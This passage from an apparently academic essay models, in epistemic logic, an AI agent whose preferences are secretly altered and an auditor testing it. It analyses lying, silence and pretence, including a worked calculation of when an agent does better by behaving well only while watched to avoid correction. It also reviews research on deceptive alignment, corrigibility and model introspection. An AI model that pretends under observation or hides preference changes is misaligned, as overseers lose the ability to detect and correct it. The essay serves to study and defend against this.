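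This is similar to giving A a separate preference order at each world, and it has a similar introspection condition. Nalls and Bjorndahl require that fᵢ(w) = fᵢ(v) whenever w ∼ᵢ v, which means that agents always know what they are able to observe. Together with the requirement that each fᵢ(w) is an equivalence relation, this condition guarantees that the updated links are equivalence relations too.

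The condition is plausible for somebody who either speaks French or does not, but less so for an agent that may or may not notice changes in itself. Let s be "A can detect changes in its own preferences", and replace *noticed* and *unnoticed* with a single event, *change*. Suppose A must know whether s is true. Then if A can detect changes and nothing has happened, A knows this in the morning and can tell U, which settles the question. In the three-event model, A can never say this, because it does not know whether it would have noticed a change. That model suits an agent that notices changes by luck, for example because it happened to wake up.

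Suppose we drop the condition, so that A does not know whether it has the ability. If A has it and D alters A, the only worlds A considers possible are those with *change*, so A knows that its preference has changed. But in one of these worlds, A lacks the ability and does not know that its preference has changed. So A knows of the change without knowing that it knows.

*A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) allows agents to be wrong about how much they notice. In its example, Ann reads a job applicant's CV and attends only to the publications, but believes that she attends to everything. Similarly, if A is sure that it would notice any change in its preferences and then fails to notice one, it will believe that nothing has changed and sincerely tell U so. We discuss this kind of honest error in the next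 section.

Belardinelli and colleagues attach two conditions to each link between events. The first must be true at the world where the link starts, and can specify what the agent is attending to. The second must be true at the world where the link ends, and can specify what the agent learns about its own attention. They prove that these models can express exactly what ordinary event models can, but are sometimes much smaller. If one fact is revealed to n agents, each of whom may or may not be attending, an ordinary event model needs at least 2ⁿ events (1,024 for ten agents), because every combination of attentive agents needs its own event, while their model grows in proportion to n. This suggests that the defect Nalls and Bjorndahl found mainly affects convenience and size, since a modeller can always write the missing uncertainty into an ordinary event model.

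### Whether the uncertainty ever ends

Even if what D can observe depends on the world, we still assume that the parties know the model. In the model, if A does not know whether D has a log, D knows that A does not know. This assumption may also be wrong, since A might have read about the log. We can add a fact for whether A has read about it, but then we have to decide who knows whether that fact is true.

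Game theorists have the same problem. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* points out that the definition of common knowledge presupposes a model that the players commonly know. *Interactive and Common Knowledge of Information Partitions* examines whether Ann can know that Bob knows something without knowing how Bob gets his information. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) describes a move from which player b can draw the right conclusion only if he knows player a's strategy, so player a can safely make the move only if she knows that he knows it. Similarly, D can rely on U to interpret a test correctly only if D knows that U knows how A makes its choices.

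Researchers disagree about whether the assumption is harmless. Heifetz (1999), in *How canonical is the canonical model?*, reports Aumann's argument that if every consistent and complete description is a world, the players necessarily know how each of them divides these worlds into cells. Heifetz replies that many other divisions fit the same descriptions, as many as there are subsets of the continuum. The descriptions therefore do not determine the links, and common knowledge of the links remains an informal assumption that somebody outside the model has to make.

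Fukuda (2021), in *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model*, tries to state the assumption inside the model. Fukuda defines the players as commonly certain of the model if, whenever one of them believes something, it is common belief that this player believes it. For knowledge, Fukuda proves that this requires all players to know exactly the same things. A, D and U fail this test. They do commonly know how each party's knowledge depends on the event, but this is a weaker condition because it doesn't require them to know which event occurred. Fukuda also shows that a standard result about rational play holds without common certainty of the model, as long as the players reason logically and each is certain of their own strategy and beliefs.

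Another approach is to look for a single model that contains every possible state of uncertainty. Fagin, Geanakoplos and colleagues, in *The Hierarchical Approach to Modeling Knowledge and Common Knowledge*, describe an infinite hierarchy that starts with an agent's beliefs about the world, then adds its beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and so on. If beliefs are ordinary probabilities, such a model can exist. *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type* (2008) proves that one universal space contains all the hierarchies in a suitably general class. *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* obtains a universal space for a weaker notion of probability if we limit the length of the formulas that describe beliefs. It also proves that no such space exists without this limit if there are at least two players and at least two states of nature. The case of A, D and U meets this condition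 because it has three parties and two possible preferences.

For any particular question, however, we need to follow only a limited number of links. Whether D knows that A knows ¬g depends only on worlds within two links of the actual one. But common knowledge depends on links at any distance. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013) gives the example of Wellington and Blücher before their attack on Napoleon at Waterloo. When Blücher receives Wellington's message, he knows that Wellington wants to attack at dawn, but Wellington does not know that he knows. When Wellington receives a reply, he knows that Blücher knows, but Blücher does not know that the reply has arrived. Each further message adds one level of knowledge about what the other knows, but no number of messages produces common knowledge. So if A wants it to be common knowledge that it noticed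 the alteration, it should announce this openly.

### What the calculations cost

Model checking means deciding whether a given formula is true in a given model. Without events, it takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the formula. Aucher and Schwarzentruber prove that model checking with event models is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Nobody knows how to solve such problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think it is impossible.

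The difficulty is that the models grow when events are repeated, as in the earlier case of ten nights on which D might alter A. Aucher and Schwarzentruber save memory by visiting the worlds one at a time instead of storing them all, but this may still take exponential time. Removing the events with reduction axioms does not help either, because it can make the formula exponentially longer. Deciding whether a formula is true in at least one model is harder still. They show that this problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time.

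De Haan and van de Pol found that model checking takes polynomial time with one agent, a single designated event in each model and no postconditions, meaning that events cannot change facts. Allowing postconditions makes the problem at least as hard as deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can be true. With two agents, model checking is PSPACE-complete, even without postconditions and with only three atoms.

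Model checking is much easier for public announcements, which only delete worlds, and takes polynomial time. But de Haan and van de Pol prove that it is PSPACE-hard for semi-private announcements, even with two agents and three atoms. The hardness arises when both of the formulas that somebody might announce can be true at the same world, because that world then splits in two. U's private tests avoid this because their two outcomes exclude each other, so each old world leads to at most one new one and the model never grows. Reasoning about U's tests therefore takes little computation, but reasoning about a long series of nights on which D may have altered A takes a lot.

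The models treat A, D and U as logically omniscient, but a real party may be unable to work out what follows from what it knows. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) studies an observer who watches a series of events and has to decide what the people involved now believe. It proves that this problem is also PSPACE-complete, and that it remains intractable even when most combinations of quantities, such as the number of agents and the size of the preconditions, are kept small. People seem to reason about each other's beliefs all the time, which is compatible with these proofs because they concern the hardest cases. A single night with three possible events is easy to work out by hand.

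## Concealment, honest error and deception

So far we have assumed that A answers every question sincerely and that its choices show what it prefers. Without these assumptions, U can form a false belief about A in several ways, only some of which involve deception.

Suppose D has reversed A's preference overnight, so that A now prefers b, and g is false. The table describes four ways U may end up believing g.

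| Case | What happens | Who believes that A prefers a? | Who intends U to believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | D does not mention the change | U, and perhaps A | D |
| Lie | D tells U that A prefers a | U, and perhaps A | D |
| Honest error | A tells U that it prefers a | U and A | not A |
| Pretence | A knows that it prefers b, but takes a while U is watching | U | A |

Our language has no way to express intentions, so let Int_i φ mean that i intends φ to be true. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) likewise combine belief, intention and communication in one logic to define several kinds of dishonesty. We can then tell the cases apart by what is true at the time and what the party in question does:

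- Silence: B_D ¬g ∧ Int_D B_U g, and D announces nothing.
- Lie: B_D ¬g ∧ Int_D B_U g, and D announces g.
- Honest error: ¬g ∧ B_A g, and A announces g.
- Pretence: B_A ¬g ∧ Int_A B_U g, and A chooses a.

Without the intention, D's silence may be innocent. D might have altered A during routine retraining and not thought it worth mentioning. D then knows that g is false while U believes that g is true, but D is not concealing anything.

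Silence and lying involve the same beliefs and intention, so only D's action separates them, and it can be unclear whether a silence counts as a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a lie requires a statement, so nobody can lie by omission unless the parties have agreed that silence counts as a signal. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, allows that silence can be a lie when people can take it as a communication. So if D has promised to report every alteration by nine o'clock, and U knows this, D lies by letting nine o'clock pass without reporting one that was made. Without such a promise, D may still be deceiving U. Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, give separate logical definitions of deception by commission and by omission. D could also tell a half-truth, for example that A took a in every test last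 week, and leave U to draw the wrong conclusion.

### When a false statement convinces the auditor

On a definition that goes back to Augustine, a liar says something they believe is false and intends someone to believe it. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) leaves out the intention and classifies announcements by what the speaker believes. D announces g sincerely if it believes g, lies if it believes ¬g, and bluffs if it believes neither, whether or not g is true. If A wrongly believes that D has reversed A's preference, and tells U that it still prefers a, A is lying even though its statement is true. If A has no opinion about whether D altered A's preference, but tells U that it prefers a, A is bluffing.

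We cannot model a lie by deleting worlds, as we did for true announcements, because the actual world would be among those deleted. We also cannot remove everybody's arrows to worlds where D does not believe g, since D would lose the arrow to its own situation and its beliefs would become inconsistent. Van Ditmarsch therefore treats the speaker and the listener differently. Let the event *lie* have the precondition B_D ¬g, and *sincere* the precondition B_D g. D can tell the two apart, but U's arrows from both lead to *sincere*. For U's beliefs after the lie, we get:

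1. [lie]B_U g
2. ↔ (B_D ¬g → B_U[sincere]g), by the axiom for events and belief
3. ↔ (B_D ¬g → B_U(B_D g → g)), because an announcement does not change A's preference

When D lies, U believes the lie if and only if U already believed that if D thinks A prefers a, D is right. U must trust both D's judgement and D's honesty, but the formula includes only trust in D's judgement because U's arrows already encode the assumption that D is honest.

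The same calculation covers A's honest error. When A sincerely says that it prefers a, U believes it if and only if U already believed B_A g → g, meaning that if A believes it prefers a, it does. If U suspects that A may have missed a change, U considers it possible that A believes g while g is false, so A's statement alone does not convince U. If U thinks that agents always know their own preferences, an honest but mistaken A will mislead U as effectively as a lying D would.

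U may already have evidence against the statement, for instance from seeing A take b. Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three kinds of listener. A credulous listener accepts the statement anyway and ends up with inconsistent beliefs, a sceptical one ignores any statement they had already ruled out, and a third kind gives up the old belief and accepts the new one. He illustrates extreme trust with the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which a man with 300 dollars in his account tells a bank clerk that he has 800. Her screen shows 300, but she concludes that the bank's data must be wrong and pays him. An auditor makes the same mistake if it dismisses its own test results because the developer contradicts them.

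### Pretending to have the old preference

A choice can mislead U in much the same way as a statement. Let *pretend* be the event in which A takes a although it believes that it prefers b, and let *natural* be the event in which A takes a because it prefers a. If U always assumes that A's choices come from its preferences, U's arrow from *pretend* leads to *natural*, which has the precondition g. This gives

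[pretend]B_U g ↔ (B_A ¬g → B_U(g → g)).

The right-hand side is always true, so U believes the pretence whatever U thinks of A's self-knowledge. If U had already ruled out g, its beliefs become inconsistent. This is a problem for auditors, because testing an agent's choices is the obvious approach when the agent may not know its own preferences.

Comparing A's statements with its choices can expose an honest error but not deception. If A sincerely believes that it still prefers a, it will say "a" and then take b, so U will notice the mismatch. If A is pretending, it will say "a" and take a, as it would if its preference had not changed. The honest agent therefore looks more suspicious than the deceptive one. To detect the deception, U has to observe a choice that A believes is unobserved.

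### Deception and confusion in bits

*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) bases its account of deception on this difference between watched and unwatched behaviour. Young compares two AI gardeners whose owners want natural-looking gardens of native plants. One has acquired a different idea of beauty and proudly shows its owner imported tulips planted in hexagons. The other knows what its owner wants but prefers whichever garden is easiest to maintain, so it plants native flowers for the owner's visits and replaces them with grass afterwards. Young calls the first failure goal drift, or confusion, and the second deceptive alignment.

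Young measures goal drift and deception with mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is 0 if X and Y are independent, and 1 bit if Y has two equally likely values and X determines which one it takes. In Young's account, goal drift makes I(intended goal; actual goal) much smaller than the uncertainty about the intended goal, and deception makes I(actual goal; behaviour) much smaller when the agent is watched than when it is not.

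These quantities describe variation across many cases, and if D's intention for A is fixed, there is no uncertainty about it to measure. Suppose instead that D makes many agents, intending half to prefer a and half to prefer b, and that an intruder then resets each agent's preference by tossing a coin. We can compare the choices of agents that act openly, the choices of agents that do what D intended whenever they are watched, and the sincere statements of agents that believe they still have the preference D intended.

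| Mutual information between | Open agents' choices | Pretenders' choices | Mistaken agents' statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| intended and actual preference | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| actual preference and watched behaviour | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| actual preference and unwatched behaviour | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| intended preference and watched behaviour | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Only the pretenders meet Young's condition for deception, so the measure correctly does not classify the agents that are mistaken about themselves as deceptive. The mistaken agents do not fit Young's description of pure goal drift either, because it requires behaviour to reflect the actual goal whether or not anyone is watching. The gardener with the tulips has the wrong goal but reports it accurately. Young's account has no category for an agent that is wrong about its own goal. An agent that thinks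 somebody is always watching, and so never stops pretending, would also produce zeros in both middle rows, and the measure would miss its deception.

The measure also has trouble with our original example if the intruder *reverses* every preference instead of tossing coins. Each agent's intended preference then perfectly predicts its actual one, so their mutual information is 1 bit, the same as if nobody had interfered. A pretender's watched choice is always the opposite of what it prefers, so the mutual information between them is also 1 bit, and the pretenders no longer count as deceptive. Mutual information measures how well one thing predicts another, not whether they agree. To detect a reversal, we would have to count how often the actual preference matches the intended one.

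U also cannot calculate most of these quantities, because U sees only how A behaves when watched and does not know what A actually prefers. Young acknowledges both difficulties. He suggests evaluating agents at unpredictable times and in ways they cannot detect.

### Does a hidden change make an agent deceptive?

If D secretly alters A, so that A's preference differs from the one U believes it has, we can conclude that A is deceptive only if we also assume that A knows of the change and gains from hiding it.

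Without the first premise, the honest error is a counterexample. A believes g, so when it tries to convince U of g, it is trying to give U a true belief. Suppose an intruder T alters A, and everyone else is sure that nothing happened. If A then tells D and U that it prefers a, and D repeats this to the public, the error misleads everyone but T, though nobody has said anything they did not believe.

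D can also exploit A's honesty. In an example from van Ditmarsch, Anne and Bill have consecutive numbers, and each knows only their own. Bill falsely claims to know Anne's number. Anne believes him, draws the wrong conclusion about his number, and sincerely announces that she knows what it is. Similarly, D could assure A that nothing happened overnight and leave A to reassure U, in which case D is deceiving U and A is not.

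If A knows of the change but gains nothing from hiding it, it has no reason to mislead U. It can take b and say that it prefers b. If both premises hold and A acts on what it stands to gain, it will deceive U when it gets the chance. We can weaken the first premise slightly. To hide its preference, A only needs to believe that it prefers b and that U may think otherwise, even if it doesn't know how it came to prefer b.

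A critic could reply that deception does not require intention. Biologists speak of deception when a cuckoo lays its eggs in another bird's nest, whatever the cuckoo believes. In this sense, an altered agent that misleads people is deceptive even if it is sincere. But we cannot predict how an agent will behave under further questioning just from knowing that it is deceptive in this sense. An honestly mistaken agent has no reason to avoid a test and may revise its belief about what it prefers when U shows it what it chose, whereas an agent that intends to deceive U will look for another explanation of its choice.

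### Why event models do not predict concealment

If A knows that it prefers b, it can tell the truth, lie, stay silent or pretend. An event model gives the result of each option. To predict which one A will take, we also need to know how much A values the results, how likely it thinks they are, and how it decides.

For example, suppose A will choose between a and b on ten mornings. A's present preference assigns one point to each b and zero to each a. U watches only the first choice. If A takes b, U reports the change and D may restore A's old preference, in which case A will take a on the other nine mornings. If A takes a, U leaves, and A can take b on the other nine mornings.

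Pretending is therefore worth 9 points. Taking b openly is worth 1 point if D restores the old preference and 10 if D does not. If D restores it with probability r, taking b openly has an expected value of 10 − 9r, so an agent that maximises expected value pretends if r is greater than 1/9. An agent that looks only at the worst possible result, as the voters did earlier, pretends if there is any chance of restoration. An agent that cares only about the first morning takes b openly. All three could have the same event model and the same knowledge.

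*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) studies this incentive in AI agents. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps pursuing it, so an agent may have reason to resist changes to its goal or to hide information that would prompt them. Hudson calls a goal *corrigible* if, in every situation, the agent's best actions are the same whether the goal is certain to persist or an authorised signal can change it. A's goal fails this test if r is greater than 1/9, because A would take b openly if its preference were certain to persist, but the risk of restoration makes it pretend.

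Hudson's remedy replaces the agent's goal with a new one in three steps:

1. Give the agent the option of rejecting any update at no cost.
2. Score each action by how well it would be expected to serve the original goal *if the agent rejected updates*, whether or not it actually does. The agent cares only about its immediate score.
3. Add a small bonus δ for accepting updates.

In our example, taking b openly now scores 10, because the calculation assumes that D's correction will not take effect. Pretending scores 9. Accepting the correction adds δ to either score, so A does best by taking b openly and letting D correct it. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible if the original goal does not value avoiding updates for its own sake. Under a further condition on how the environment responds to the agent's goal, the agent serves the original goal just as well as before until somebody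 sends an update signal.

Hudson tested the method in two simple grid worlds. In one, an agent earned rewards for picking both ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. An agent could therefore keep its old goal by behaving well when supervised, which is close to what A does when it pretends. Of the methods tested, the transformed goal kept the agent's behaviour closest to that of an agent that faced no updates. A large reward for being updated also worked fairly well, but agents often ignored ripe fruit next to them to seek an update. The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* also reports corrigible behaviour in language models that received the new goal in their prompts.

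The remedy works better against pretence than against silence. A gives up a morning with b by pretending, so it now has a reason not to pretend. But if A can prevent a correction by saying nothing, and gives up nothing by doing so, silence and disclosure score the same. Hudson notes that the remedy does not strictly discourage an agent from avoiding updates when it gives up nothing to avoid them, and that any duty to keep people informed would have to come from the original goal. The remedy also depends on who sets the goal. D could apply it when training A, but an intruder who secretly replaced A's goal could leave it out.

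## Evidence on whether people and language models know their changed preferences

An agent can conceal a change in its preferences only if it has some idea of what they have become. We need experiments to find out how often real agents have this knowledge. Most experiments so far test only one of the four kinds of self-knowledge described earlier, usually whether the agent knows what it prefers now.

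### Choice blindness

In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), people pointed out the swap in only 13 per cent of these trials. In most of the others, they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Later experiments found the same effect, called *choice blindness*, with sounds, tastes, smells and moral opinions.

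The swap itself changes what people receive but not what they prefer. These experiments therefore test whether people know which option they preferred a few seconds ago, which is the kind of knowledge we represented with the atom h. They are evidence about hidden preference change only if people also come to prefer the option they received.

Detection rates vary widely. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 107 of the 264 alterations that experimenters made to their ratings (40.5 per cent). In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces and 18 per cent of swaps between sad ones. The 87 adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* pointed out about one swap in ten at the time, but afterwards reported more than half of all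 the swaps.

This difference suggests that some people notice a swap and say nothing. To test this, Grassi and colleagues asked 41 people to choose between pairs of photographs on a computer. Eight times per person, the computer then showed them the photograph they had not chosen. People reported 56 per cent of these swaps immediately. The experimenters then revealed the swaps and asked everyone to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30 pairs. People picked 84 per cent of the swapped pairs and only 3 per cent of the others. They also recognised 83 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time. Of ten people who had never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

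Grassi and colleagues also measured people's pupils, which widen when something surprises them. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported the swaps. This is weaker evidence of awareness, because part of a person might register a mismatch the person cannot report. We allowed for something similar when we split A into a choosing part and an answering part.

A second experiment, in which 23 people chose between faces, gave a less clear result. People reported 60 per cent of the swaps at once and later recognised only 29 per cent of the rest. But they failed to recognise almost half of the swaps they *had* reported, so the later test misses many swaps that people noticed. If people forget reported and unreported swaps at the same rate, a rough calculation that allows for false recognitions suggests that they noticed about half of the swaps they did not report.

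Choice blindness therefore seems to be less common than the original 13 per cent suggests, though these results may not fully apply to sleight of hand. People handed the wrong photograph by an experimenter may have more reason to doubt their memory, or be reluctant to accuse the experimenter of a trick.

The evidence is mixed on whether people come to prefer a rejected option when it is presented as their choice. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier experiments in which people liked the rejected option more within seconds of receiving it. Grassi and colleagues cite similar findings about political attitudes and voting intentions, as well as studies with opposite findings. They suspect that people changed their minds and then partly forgot their original choice.

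If somebody's preference shifts after a swap they did not notice, they may know what they prefer now but wrongly believe they always preferred it. This would be a hidden change in our sense. But somebody who noticed the swap and then changed their mind knows that their preference has changed. If neither person mentions the swap, we cannot tell them apart. A third person may have been almost indifferent from the start, so accepting the other photograph involves little change of preference. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were less likely to report a swap when they had been less confident of their choice.

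### Models that describe preferences instilled by training

*Fine-tuning* lets experimenters change a language model's preferences, or something close to them, much faster than they could change a person's. It means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes the parameters that determine its answers. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from *Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) that used examples of choices to make models risk-seeking or risk-averse. The models could then report which tendency they had, although the examples never stated it and the models could not see the examples while answering.

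Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report their preferences in more detail. They invented 100 characters, each of whom repeatedly faced one kind of decision. For example, "Macbeth" chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the experimenters drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character then chose the option with the higher total

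ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅,

where xᵢ is the option's score on attribute i and ωᵢ is the weight of that attribute. The experimenters fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They estimated from further choices which weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine being each character and to say how heavily they weighed each attribute.

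The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that guided their choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, it was 0.10 and −0.01. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result they cite for people, about 0.80. The training also improved reports about characters whose preferences the fine-tuning had not covered.

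This experiment tests whether a model knows the preferences it currently uses when playing a character. Nobody asked the models whether these preferences were new. A model could report every weight perfectly and still assume it had always weighed flats this way. In our example, this corresponds to an agent that knows it prefers b but cannot tell whether it ever preferred a.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure computer code. Such training can make a model harmful in ways unrelated to trivia or code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to undo the damage. At each stage, the models rated themselves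 on scales such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the harmful end, the average self-rating was 0.04 at the start, 0.53 after the harmful training and 0.19 after the repair.

The self-ratings therefore followed the changes, but each rating covered only the model's state at the time. We learn that a model has changed by comparing its ratings from different stages, which does not show that the model knows it has changed.

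The ratings were also less accurate after the repair. In the trivia models, the repair lowered self-rated harmfulness by about three quarters but measured harmfulness by only about two fifths, mainly because the two smaller models remained more harmful than their self-ratings indicated. The high ratings after the harmful training also have a simpler possible explanation. A model that now gives harmful answers to all sorts of questions may call itself evil because of the same tendency, without assessing its own behaviour.

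### Self-knowledge or general knowledge

A model can describe itself accurately without any special access to its own states. It might draw conclusions from its earlier answers, as anyone else could, or it might know how AI models usually behave. Researchers therefore ask whether models have *privileged access*, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains as a way of knowing one's own states that is unavailable to others, such as knowing that one is hungry without watching oneself eat.

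The same paper gives the example of an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan (2025). After writing a sentence, a model could correctly judge its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choice is. But a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well, so having written the sentence gave the first model no advantage.

Plunkett and colleagues kept the choices and the reports in separate conversations, so the models could not infer the weights from choices they could see. Because the weights were random, general knowledge about flats would not help, and the original models' poor results confirm this. However, the experiment does not establish privileged access, because anyone who had seen the choices could also have estimated the weights. Plunkett and colleagues also say that fine-tuning on the choices may have taught the models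 to give matching reports without introspection.

*Looking Inward* (2024) makes a stronger case for privileged access. Models trained to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions did so better than other models trained on the same data about those answers. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) found no evidence of privileged access in 21 open models tested on grammar and word prediction. If a model had such access, its statements about language should match the probabilities it gives to sentences better than a nearly identical model's statements do.

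Neither experiment is about preferences, but Blandfort and Pawar (2026) come closer in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often models did things such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected, and asked each model to predict how its own rate would vary between situations. They used nine sets of tests and twelve model set-ups, including recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and the model's actual behaviour.

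| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answers about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

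A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general. They also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). The models did behave differently from one another, especially in tests where they acted as agents, so there were differences for them to know about. The one clear effect of asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general was that it understated harmful behaviour.

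This experiment and that of Plunkett and colleagues tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Plunkett and colleagues instilled precise preferences through thousands of examples and asked about those preferences directly. Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked about tendencies that the models already had and that show up only across many situations. A model may be able to report a preference it has just learned from examples but not its tendencies in general. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

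Privileged access matters most to an auditor when other evidence is missing. A's statements may add little, even if accurate, when U has already watched A choose many times. If U has never seen A in a particular kind of situation, U needs A to know something that U cannot work out from other models.

### Asking models whether they have changed

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a model knows that it has changed. The researchers collected 213 fine-tuned versions of two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, from a public website. Many had been fine-tuned for purposes unrelated to safety, so any effect on their safety was a side effect. For 13 kinds of harmful request, such as requests for help with fraud, the researchers measured whether each version had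 become more or less willing to comply than the original model. They then asked each version whether it had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same.

They also trained *introspection adapters*, small added components that help a fine-tuned model answer such questions. An adapter learns from many other fine-tuned versions, each paired with the right answers. In their new design, the adapter receives the original parameters' output and the fine-tuning's contribution as separate inputs, which gives it something like a record of the alteration. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for fine-tuned versions not used to train the adapters.

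| Model and kind of request | Always giving the most common answer | Model asked directly | Model with the new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, kinds used in training | 64.6 | 12.9 | 72.6 |
| Gemma, kinds used in training | 53.7 | 29.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen, new kinds | 48.4 | 22.3 | 56.3 |
| Gemma, new kinds | 51.0 | 31.8 | 51.9 |

Random guessing would score 33.3 per cent, so the models did worse than chance when asked directly. They seem to have given much the same answer whatever had happened to them, rather than knowing the right answer and reversing it. Yoshida and colleagues also report a score that averages performance over the three possible answers, and on this score the models did only slightly better than a model with the same accuracy that gave one answer every time. We would expect such uniform answers from an agent that cannot tell change from no change.

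The adapters helped, but for Gemma on new kinds of requests they did hardly better than always giving the most common answer. Yoshida and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states, which overall did about as well as the adapters. The internal states therefore contained some information about the change that was missing from the models' answers. This resembles our divided agent, whose answering part has no access to the ranking behind its choices.

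A model can also describe a preference or tendency that it no longer has. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models to predict their own behaviour, using records of how each model had behaved. The models learned to do this, but the training also changed their behaviour. Their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training, which is an honest error in our terms.

*Looking Inward* reports the opposite result, that trained models adjust their predictions when their behaviour changes. The results may differ because *Looking Inward* asked models to predict their answer to a single question. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by working out the answer and then describing it, in which case a changed model would describe its new answer. A model can't use this shortcut to predict how often it behaves in a certain way across many situations.

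### Noticing an alteration as it happens

Some researchers alter a model while it is running and test whether it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes one such method, called *concept injection*. Lindsey recorded the internal activity that a word such as "poetry" produces in a model, subtracted the average activity for other words, and added the result to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey first told the model that the experimenter could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one.

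Claude Opus 4.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, detected and correctly named a concept injected into its internal activations in about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. This tests whether a model can detect that something has altered it, but the alteration is a temporarily injected concept, not a changed preference.

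Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective awareness only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that causal link must not pass through the model's earlier output. The model must also have recognised the state internally, rather than merely being inclined to say a word associated with it.

The injections test whether the report depends causally on the state, since the experimenters changed the state themselves and then looked for a change in the report. To rule out inference from the model's own words, Lindsey counted only trials in which the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept. The injections did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated yes-or-no questions, which suggests that a general bias toward yes does not explain the reports. Lindsey concedes that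 the evidence for the fourth requirement is indirect.

With a 20 per cent success rate, a "yes" from Opus 4.1 is much more informative than a "no". If half the trials contain an injection and the model detects one in five injections with no false alarms, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to about 44 per cent.

Telling the model about injections beforehand also seems to matter. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials suggested awareness of the injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also tells its models in advance that half of the trials will contain an injection. A model warned this way already considers an alteration possible, whereas an agent that D alters in secret may assume that nothing has happened.

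A model may also notice an injection without knowing what was injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that open models detected that something was wrong even when they could not reliably name the injected concept, and that they often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". These models are like an agent in our example that knows something altered it but not what it now prefers.

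Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found clear signs inside another model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, that it had detected the injections. The signs faded in its last layers, and the model usually denied noticing anything, reporting only 0.3 per cent of the injections. After it had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Like the people who kept quiet about the swapped photographs, the model seems to have detected more than it reported.

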